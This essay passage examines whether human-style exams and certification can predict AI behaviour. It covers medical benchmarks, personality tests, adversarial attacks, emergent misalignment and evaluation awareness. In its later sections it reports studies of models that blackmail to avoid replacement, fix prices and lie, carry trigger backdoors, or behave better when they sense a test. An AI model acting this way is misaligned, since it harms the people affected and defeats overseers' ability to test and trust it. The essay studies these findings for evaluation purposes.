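Memorization is the easiest of these to test for and probably explains less than critics assume. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 the first half of licensing questions and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. It could not, which is evidence against memorization but not conclusive, since a model might remember an answer without being able to recite the question. The FDA lists contamination, the presence of test questions in training text, as a problem with public tests. Human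 boards have the same problem when questions leak, but a question in the training text helps every copy of the model rather than one candidate on one exam.

A system can perform much worse in practice than on its exam because the exam was poor, even if its cognition isn't strange. Bergman's warning example is a program from the medical records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The developer had reported much better results. The program was a fairly simple statistical formula, so strange cognition didn't cause its failure. It had been trained on records from other hospitals, and those records partly reflected what doctors had already noticed.

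The Glianorex study also belongs mostly under this heading, because its questions contained cues to the answers. But it hints at something non-human, since the doctors saw the same cues and could not use them. An exam that is fair for doctors can therefore be a poor one for models, and an examiner who has only watched humans take it would have no reason to suspect this. The effects of typos and extra spaces, and the opposite advice about the brain bleed, are better evidence of non-human cognition, though these effects are modest or rare and come from models of 2024 or earlier.

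### Questionnaires about character

Licensing boards check character separately from knowledge. The nearest equivalent that researchers have tried with language models is a personality questionnaire, which lets them test more directly whether a model's answers mean what the same answers mean in people. People's answers to such questionnaires group into five fairly independent traits. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Tom Sühr and colleagues told models to play many different characters, to get a varied sample, and found that the five traits did not separate as clearly. The models also often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as being introverted and being extraverted.

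This is a failure of measurement invariance. A model's conscientiousness score may equal a nurse's and yet mean something else, or nothing. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. With carefully worded prompts, they obtained consistent scores from larger models, and when they instructed a model to have a certain personality, its social media posts matched its questionnaire answers. But writing a post in character is quite similar to filling in a questionnaire in character, and an examiner wants to know how the model behaves when it isn't describing itself.

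In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues tested whether language models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behavior. After the questionnaires, they gave the models tasks on which human personality has known effects, including a risk-taking game and a test of whether the model gives in to a user's opinion. Only about a quarter of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only about half of those ran in the direction expected from people, as would happen by chance. Instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers a lot but its behavior much less.

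Questionnaires also predict people's behavior only weakly, but usually in the right direction. A board that preferred nurses who call themselves careful would get slightly more careful nurses, but Han's results suggest that a board that chose models this way might just as easily get less careful ones.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Most of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and newer models have tended to do better. On Bedi's altered questions, the two models trained to reason step by step lost the least accuracy. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google (2025) ran text consultations with patient actors and found that specialists rated their medical model above primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures, including history-taking, which GPT-4 seemed to do poorly in Johri's conversations. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI built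 with 262 physicians, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% in 2025, compared with 32% for GPT-4o from the year before.

The Oxford trial is weak evidence about models released in 2026 until somebody repeats it with them, and a repeat might or might not find the same result. The models already named the right condition 95% of the time when they had the full description, so more medical knowledge would add little. It might help if a model asked about what the patient left out and checked that he understood the answer, and developers have been training for this. Google's result doesn't settle whether this would work with real patients, because actors with a prepared case are easier to interview than frightened people who don't know which symptom matters.

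The exam also becomes less useful as models improve. When several models score above 95%, chance and badly written questions account for much of the remaining difference between them, and they all meet a requirement to match the median human. A regulator could write a harder exam, but the present one failed to predict the Oxford results because it included no conversation with a patient, not because it was too easy. A board can safely leave that out when the candidate has spent years at medical school talking to patients.

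## Experiments that compare human and machine mistakes

To show that a model fails in a way people don't, researchers need to know how people do on the same task. They have tried to compare models and people on definitions, simple puzzles, pictures and the board game Go. Some of these comparisons are much better than others, and in one of the most striking experiments, researchers didn't give the questions to people.

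### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often a model that can define a concept goes on to misuse it. They treated a correct definition as the "keystone," or sign of understanding, because a person who can explain what a haiku is can presumably recognize one. They called errors that followed a correct definition "potemkins." In their opening example, GPT-4o clearly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but produces words that don't rhyme when it has to write in that scheme. When asked whether the words rhyme, it correctly answers no.

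In the experiment, researchers asked seven models, all released by early 2025, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice), and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly.

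| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an example of a technique, about friendship, using dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

Only the first of the three error rates is scaled. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean pure guessing. A model would score 0.55 if it knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers, and halves all three rates to undo it. But Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled the rates for generating and editing, so models did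 get about 40% of those tasks wrong. Those tasks were harder than classifying, although the reported rates make classifying look worst.

It is less clear how many of the errors come from misunderstanding a concept. The generation task had other requirements, so a model could fail a game theory question by repeating a number in a payoff table that was supposed to have no repeats. About 80% of the editing answers came from game theory, so the overall rate for editing is a poor measure of performance on poems or biases.

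The bias questions have a different problem, because anyone would struggle to tell from one post whether a stranger is catastrophizing. Models had to decide whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the answer that at least two of three psychologists chose counted as correct. Claude-3.5 disagreed with the psychologists about 31% of the time. Yet experts accepted every example it wrote or edited of the biases it had defined correctly. If it had misunderstood the biases, some of those examples should have been bad too. The difficulty of judging the posts probably explains some of the disagreement.

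The biggest gap is the lack of a human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that people would fail these tasks too with selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme example is convincing, but it can't show how often such mistakes occur. Many students who can define an equilibrium in which players randomize would struggle to build a game in which players randomize with exactly the stated probabilities. The LessWrong critic guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, but wishes someone had checked. If people who gave correct definitions also misclassified 20% of the examples, only about 8 percentage points of the models' 28% would need an explanation that doesn't apply to people.

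A newer paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), defines a similar gap for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, feel or intend. The gap is a model's accuracy at identifying a mental state minus its accuracy at using that state, for instance to predict what someone will do next. The paper also reports both accuracies, because a gap near zero could mean that a model is good at both or bad at both. The same gap could be measured in people, which would show whether a model's gap is unusual.

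### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could fail to use a concept because its idea of the concept is consistent but wrong, or because it has no stable idea of it. An examiner will expose a consistent error with a few good questions, but an inconsistent one may not appear during the test.

To separate the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate queries, they asked each model whether its own examples were instances of the concept. They doubled the rate of disagreement, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is equivalent to random guessing. The scores averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 according to the paper's text, though the lowest in its table is 0.03. GPT-4o had the highest score, so it contradicted itself about 32% of the time.

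This test needs no human marker, but it doesn't quite prove that a model holds conflicting ideas, because many people can recognize a bad sonnet and still write one. A person would usually notice the bad line and fix it before handing the poem in. Models that reason at length before answering can do the same, and two of them, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest scores, at 0.03 and 0.04. So this kind of inconsistency may be largely limited to models that answer without checking.

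A second automated test started from multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, answered them, and then marked its own answers. It also marked versions to which it had deliberately added a subtle error, because a marker that approved everything would otherwise look perfect. On average, the marking was wrong or inconsistent 31% of the time, which gives a score of 0.62 after doubling. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong.

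Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the true potemkin rate, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers, which the test would miss. But this holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding a concept, and ambiguous questions, arithmetic slips and biased grading also cause disagreement. A model that approved everything would miss every planted error and score close to 1, however well it understood the concepts. The models also rank quite differently on the two tests. Gemini-2.0 rarely contradicted itself on the first test but had the worst rate on the second, 0.86. Claude-3.5 had one of the worst scores on the first and the best on the second.

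Biased marking is a real possibility, even in much newer models. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an official software vocabulary and made a subtly false version of each, for example by removing "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter or swapping a key noun for a related one. They then asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each definition was correct.

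The researchers expected the models to accept nearly all the genuine definitions, which had probably been in their training text, and to miss many of the false ones. Instead, most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many genuine ones, sometimes inventing a fault. Opus 4.6, by contrast, often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Software engineers might also dispute some of the official wording, so not every rejection is a sign of poor understanding. The results show that specialists can still be wrong about which way current models will err, though this experiment isn't a repeat of the potemkin experiment.

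### What people expect after seeing one answer

An examiner's expectations matter because an odd pattern of errors does harm only when somebody relies on a different pattern. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

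For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. When they did, they were fairly consistent. Given one pair that changed someone's estimate and one that didn't, a small language model trained on people's judgments ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that people infer more from a failure than from a success. They expect a model that fails an easy question to fail a hard one, but conclude little about the hard one when it gets the easy one right.

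This reasoning is sensible when applied to people, but it led participants to make wrong predictions about Llama-2, a model from 2023. Llama-2 correctly calculated how much extra income a household would spend, so people expected it to solve a one-line arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but not one about whether stabbing someone was worse than taking away a child's games. It also tracked one soccer player through a series of position swaps, then failed on a nearly identical question.

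Errors like these can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user tries each briefly, then trusts the first with 100 arithmetic questions and the second with 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The first gets everything right and the second gets 100 of its 300 questions wrong, although it can answer everything the first can.

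Vafa and colleagues report that something like this happens with real models when mistakes have serious consequences. They scored how well people's expectations, as predicted by the small model, matched the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 came first for users willing to rely on a model they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, and last for users who required 99%. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model. At that threshold, the score is almost exactly the average probability people gave to the model being wrong on questions it did get wrong. So people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that better models mislead people more. It is more worrying that people were too confident in all eight models on the questions they failed.

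The survey showed people only one answer at a time, while an examiner sees hundreds. People may also have learned more about models since 2024. Still, the participants were reasoning as examiners do when they assume that someone who answers a hard question correctly could also answer easier related ones.

### Failing where people expect difficulty

If the same questions were hard for models and people, an examiner could still infer from a model's success on hard questions that it would succeed on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, using five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, questions about the location of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. They used a survey to find out what people expected to be difficult. People expected addition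 to be harder mainly when it required more carrying, and anagrams to be harder when they had more letters.

Human expectations were a good guide to the overall trend. Almost every model in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families did worse as tasks became harder for people. This supports the shared-psychology premise, at least for difficulty.

But the models also failed on tasks that people find very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. Science was an exception, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. For most tasks, users could not safely stop checking the models' answers at any level of difficulty. Human exams are badly suited to finding this problem because their designers throw out questions that everybody gets right.

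The models also didn't decline to answer more often as questions got harder. Earlier versions, trained only to predict text, often produced something that wasn't an answer. Further training to follow instructions mostly replaced these useless replies with plausible wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the people accepted many wrong ones. Relying on their checks came close to being safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. Most participants were not experts, so trained staff might do better at checking answers in their own field.

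The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures from newer systems, including o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the failures still occurred, but not how often.

There is better evidence that developers can teach models to decline to answer. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on obscure factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% and got 26% wrong, although it also got slightly fewer right. The lack of caution that Zhou and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how developers train and reward a model, and an examiner could reasonably require a test for it.

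### Whether a network misses the same pictures

Vision researchers have done the most careful comparisons, because they can show the same pictures to people and to networks and record every answer. A person and a network that both get 80% right may miss the same pictures or completely different ones. Error consistency measures how often both are right or both are wrong on the same picture, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

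Suppose a person and a network each look at 100 pictures and each misidentify 20. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would match on 68. Error consistency is the amount by which they exceed this figure, divided by the most they could exceed it by:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

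| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures on which they match | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced this use of the measure in 2020. They found that people agreed with one another about which pictures were hard, and so did networks, even ones with quite different designs. But agreement between people and networks was only a little above chance, so an examiner who knew which pictures people misidentify would have learned almost nothing about which ones a network would miss.

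Geirhos and a larger group tested newer networks in 2021, using pictures distorted in various ways. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the distorted sets, but they still tended to misclassify different pictures than people did. Networks trained on far more images often agreed with people more closely. The gap in accuracy therefore closed faster than the gap in the pattern of errors, so a high score doesn't show that a network fails in the way people do.

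The agreement among networks gives more support to the weaker premise that dog trainers rely on, that a candidate comes from a population with known ways of failing. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found similar agreement among language models, whose mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. An examiner could therefore use one model's records to predict another's errors, but a hospital gains less from having a second model check the first.

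### Pictures altered to mislead

Networks also make mistakes that tests on ordinary pictures would not reveal. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such pictures in 2013. In a 2014 experiment, a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 58% confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like static, the network labeled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

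An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel to increase the error, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it. Each change can be tiny because a picture has many thousands of pixels, and the changes all push the answer in the same direction.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that when a network makes a mistake no person would make, it is often relying on real patterns in the picture. They altered pictures so that a network mistook, say, dogs for cats, then labeled those pictures "cat" and trained a new network on them. Every label in this training set looked wrong to a person, yet the new network could recognize cats in ordinary pictures reasonably well. It must have learned from faint patterns that really do go with cats but that people can't see or don't use.

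*Reasons not to trust AI*, a LessWrong post, calls features like these "alien concepts" and treats adversarial inputs as the main evidence for them.

People are not completely immune to pictures altered to fool neural networks. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that such pictures could push people toward the wrong answer when shown for only a fraction of a second. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture, such as a vase of flowers, after altering one to make networks classify it as a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the altered version slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. Human vision therefore seems to respond a little to some of the same patterns, but a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from a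 network's confident classification of a panda as a gibbon.

### Whether odd errors matter at work

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. One comparison is with image networks, which adversarial examples can fool but which may still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data.

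This seems right for accidents. Ordinary photographs don't contain the exact pattern that makes a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, so a network that sorts photographs may never receive one that does. The argument weakens as a system handles more cases, since even rare kinds of input will turn up. It also depends on nobody wanting the system to fail. A patient who wants a drug that he shouldn't have might try many wordings until one works, and if he posts it online, others can use it. Utah's prescription pilot reduces this risk by excluding the drugs that people most often misuse.

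Experiments in Go show how much difference a determined opponent makes. KataGo, a freely available program, learned largely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program only to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the new program.

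In its most effective attack, the attacking program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to defend the ring until it is too late. A decent human player would see the threat. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other top Go programs.

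Before this, KataGo's record would have satisfied almost any examiner. It had played an enormous number of games, with excellent results against strong opponents. In ordinary games it was as good as its record suggested, which supports Carlsmith's argument for those games. But the record didn't show how badly KataGo could lose, because neither its human opponents nor its own copies had any reason to play in the way that later beat it.

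The weakness proved hard to repair. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses: training KataGo on positions from the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and building a Go program with a different kind of network. The first two helped against attacks the program had already seen, but new attackers trained against each program still won roughly 78% to 91% of their games. Most used another version of the ring. The programs had apparently learned to recognize particular attacks without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. A human player would probably learn this from a single lost game.

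## How AI systems behave inside and outside tests

KataGo's weakness was a missing skill, and nobody suspects the program of hiding it from its testers. An AI agent that answers email or advises patients could also go wrong because of its motives, meaning whatever in it regularly pushes its behavior toward some results and away from others. Licensing boards mostly take a person's motives for granted. People disagree about whether examiners can do the same with a language model, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same good behavior.

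### The argument for strange drives

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a powerful AI will pursue something that looks pointless and alien to people, though nobody asked it to and it has no ill will toward them. They expect the AI to have a complicated mix of drives, few of which match what its developers intended, because many different drives could produce behavior that scores well in training.

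Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in October 2025 that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but led people with factories to invent Oreos. Someone who watched only the ancestors could not have told whether they wanted health or sweetness, because both led to the same meals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that the mechanisms behind an AI's present behavior will similarly settle into a new pattern when the AI becomes smarter or gains control over its own inputs.

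If so, a good record is weak evidence. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, warns against concluding that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is 95% nice. Examiners reason roughly this way about people, and it usually works, because few people would be considerate to patients for years for reasons other than caring about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to have human concerns, but they say "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is vastly easier but still hopeless. The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because people disagree about how small a target human concerns are, and the monkeys, unlike the AI, have not learned from human writing.

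### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered them in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he accepts that AI motives may well be strange and mostly questions how much follows from that.

Carlsmith starts with the order in which a network learns things. Evolution could not have given our ancestors a direct desire for genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. But a language model learns what people mean by honesty and harm from text before developers start training it as an assistant, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith concedes that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it. This is also true of some people, including the psychopathic prisoners who charm their way to early release.

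He also complains that pessimists count only half the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, turned hostile toward some users in 2023, many people concluded that AI motives were hard to control. Assistants have since handled a great many unfamiliar requests without turning hostile, and he thinks this should count as evidence against that conclusion. He is right in principle, but the two kinds of evidence are not equally strong. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a model with strange drives to behave well wherever the situation resembles its training, so good behavior there fits both views. Good behavior is stronger evidence if the situation is really new, the model could gain by behaving badly, and it has no sign that anyone is watching.

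Carlsmith adds that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task or protecting a value that developers had trained into them. In a December 2025 talk, he said that no model had yet reasoned that it was an alien with no use for human values and should therefore plot against humans. He quoted a passage that a model wrote to itself while deciding whether to cheat, and the passage kept repeating phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". He finds it unclear what to make of this. The wording is alien, but the model was considering whether to cheat and who might notice, as a person might.

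An AI with unlimited power to run the world would need almost exactly the right values to be safe, but he argues, in the most important part of his reply, that nobody should be building one. An assistant has to follow instructions and refuse certain options, such as seizing power. Suppose one AI avoids lying because of the human concept of honesty, and another because of "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty in every training case. The second AI may still refuse every lie that matters, just as we can trust two honest people who disagree about odd cases.

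A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that a system that searches hard for the best option will consider very unusual ones, where honesty and schmonesty are most likely to differ. The ring attack on KataGo is an example of what an intensive search can find. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good place to look for problems. But he replied that a refusal works like a filter, so the AI only has to reject dishonest actions, not find the most honest one possible, which puts less strain on the concept of honesty. However, an AI that also pursues a long-term goal has a reason to look for harmful ways to reach it that the filter misses, and he counts this among the main unsolved problems.

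He concedes that if a model's motives are unlike ours, people will find it harder to predict how those motives apply in a new case and harder to rule out that the model is faking. For an examiner, this is the most important point. He even suggests that being human-like more or less means behaving well in new situations. That definition is no use for certification, because an examiner wants to establish that a candidate is human-like in order to predict its conduct at work, and under this definition she would already have to know that conduct.

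Carlsmith also wants developers to test a model at the level of ability it will have in deployment, and only then to give it more freedom. Human certification meets this condition with almost no extra effort. If someone got to know a computer emulation of a person's brain very well, then gave it a high-stakes job and a drug that raised its intelligence and altered its psychology, much of what they had learned would no longer apply.

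### Training on bad code

Resolving the dispute requires experiments in which researchers teach a model one thing and look at what else changes. The best known is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

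The effect depended on both the insecure code and the purpose the examples gave for it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was absent when the training code was secure, and also when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational.

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility toward humans. This is rare direct evidence on whether specialists can foresee how a model will extend what it has learned. In this case they couldn't, though this was only one finding, and rating surprise is a little different from making a prediction.

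The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterward because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Even that rate would be easy to detect, since a model that gives a bad answer 6% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 50 such questions without one. But an exam for programmers wouldn't include these questions, because examiners don't suspect that a programmer who leaves security holes in his code also wants to enslave humanity.

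Other kinds of bad training data have a stronger effect than insecure code. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a study at Imperial College London in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports all produced higher rates of misaligned answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on these three kinds of advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time when asked 168 questions on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect with wrong advice on eight subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

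An examiner can't always catch a problem by reading the training data. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Evans, describes a study in which his team added 90 biographical facts to the data, such as a favorite composer. Each fact was harmless on its own, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

However, many models do not become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became reliably worse after the insecure code, and three more did so in one of the two runs. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually avoided it. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned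 to cheat on real coding tasks, although it deceived people and undermined oversight more often. The effect is real, but it varies so much with the model and the training that the rate in one experiment does not reliably predict the rate in another.

### Whether the model takes on a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* that makes these results look much less alien. They argue that a network that learns to predict text has to learn to imitate the people and characters in it. Later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Every training example then serves as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

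Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a network on such code makes it more likely to portray the Assistant as malicious in other conversations too. If the customer asked for insecure code, writing it suggests only obedience. The same reasoning can also explain why a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds began to state that the United States has 38 states, since a person who used those names would probably be living in the nineteenth century.

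On this account, emergent misalignment is a familiar pattern of failure, in which one kind of misconduct predicts others. Doctors with a record of unprofessional behavior at medical school, for example, were more likely to face discipline later. But the model's pattern is far more extreme. Programmers who hide their mistakes seldom go on to praise dictators, though a villain in a thriller might do both. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced internal patterns that drive emergent misalignment back to web text about villains and domination. An examiner who relied on this account would need to know how writers portray bad people as well as how such people behave.

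Wang and colleagues found that further training on 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This fits the idea that the model was playing a role and returned to an earlier one better than the idea that it had a person's lasting character, since 200 routine tasks wouldn't reform a malicious employee. Some of their models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

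Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the network's internal activity. Questions closer to the training data got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Distance made no difference when they simply told a model to play an evil character. They also rewrote the same training material in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer functions, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the network's activity beforehand.

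These results are strong evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's version, in which training makes some characters more likely and others less, so a bad one may appear for some questions and not for others. One could also argue that a function returning bad medical advice is weaker evidence about its author than the advice itself would be, since programmers often write placeholder text. But such defenses are easy to devise after seeing the results. The persona account would be more useful to an examiner if somebody used it to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly, and those predictions were more accurate than the ones from Li's distance measure.

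Marks and colleagues discuss mistakes that don't look human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, contradicted themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and complied with harmful requests that came with a string of gibberish. They attribute these mistakes to the network that plays the character rather than to the character, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This is plausible, but almost any strange error could be explained this way, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous to a patient whichever of the two was at fault. The account gives reason to expect human-like intentions, but not human-like competence. Its proponents are also unsure whether all of a model's goal-directed behavior comes from the character.

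Human-like intentions could also be bad. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition and resentment. They mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Any examiner would understand this behavior but might not see it in an exam, because people who fix prices behave well in front of regulators.

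### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models a mix of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as the likelier test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

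Models have since begun to mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had seen no flagrant misconduct, but the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo thought its good behavior was weak evidence.

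Evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 learned that a fictional company was about to replace it, and had an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Every run was a test, and the ones that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence because they intervened on models' written reasoning. Covert misbehavior decreased when they made models more aware of being tested and increased when they made them less aware.

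Models can also learn to behave differently in tests by being trained on text about themselves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then added such notes whenever it could infer that it was being evaluated. This behavior was harmless, but a large literature now describes models that behave better when tested, and future models will probably be trained on that literature.

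In an extreme case, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about half the time when the trigger was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An examiner who didn't know the trigger would have passed this model. In principle, any reliable sign that a model is doing real work rather than being tested could act as such a trigger.

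Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the examiner will observe misconduct in 0.1% of all tests, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognizes 99%, she will observe it in 0.01%. She could correct for this if she knew how often the model recognized a test, but she can't rely on the model's output to show this.

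People behave better under observation too. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically monitored hand-washing dispensers in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often where an auditor was visible. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted to American hospitals during weeks with surprise inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after.

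People also behave differently under test than they ordinarily do, as the studies of typical and maximum performance found. But a nurse whom nobody is watching only washes her hands less often; she doesn't start blackmailing people. Nobody has shown that models' unobserved behavior stays similarly close to their behavior under test.

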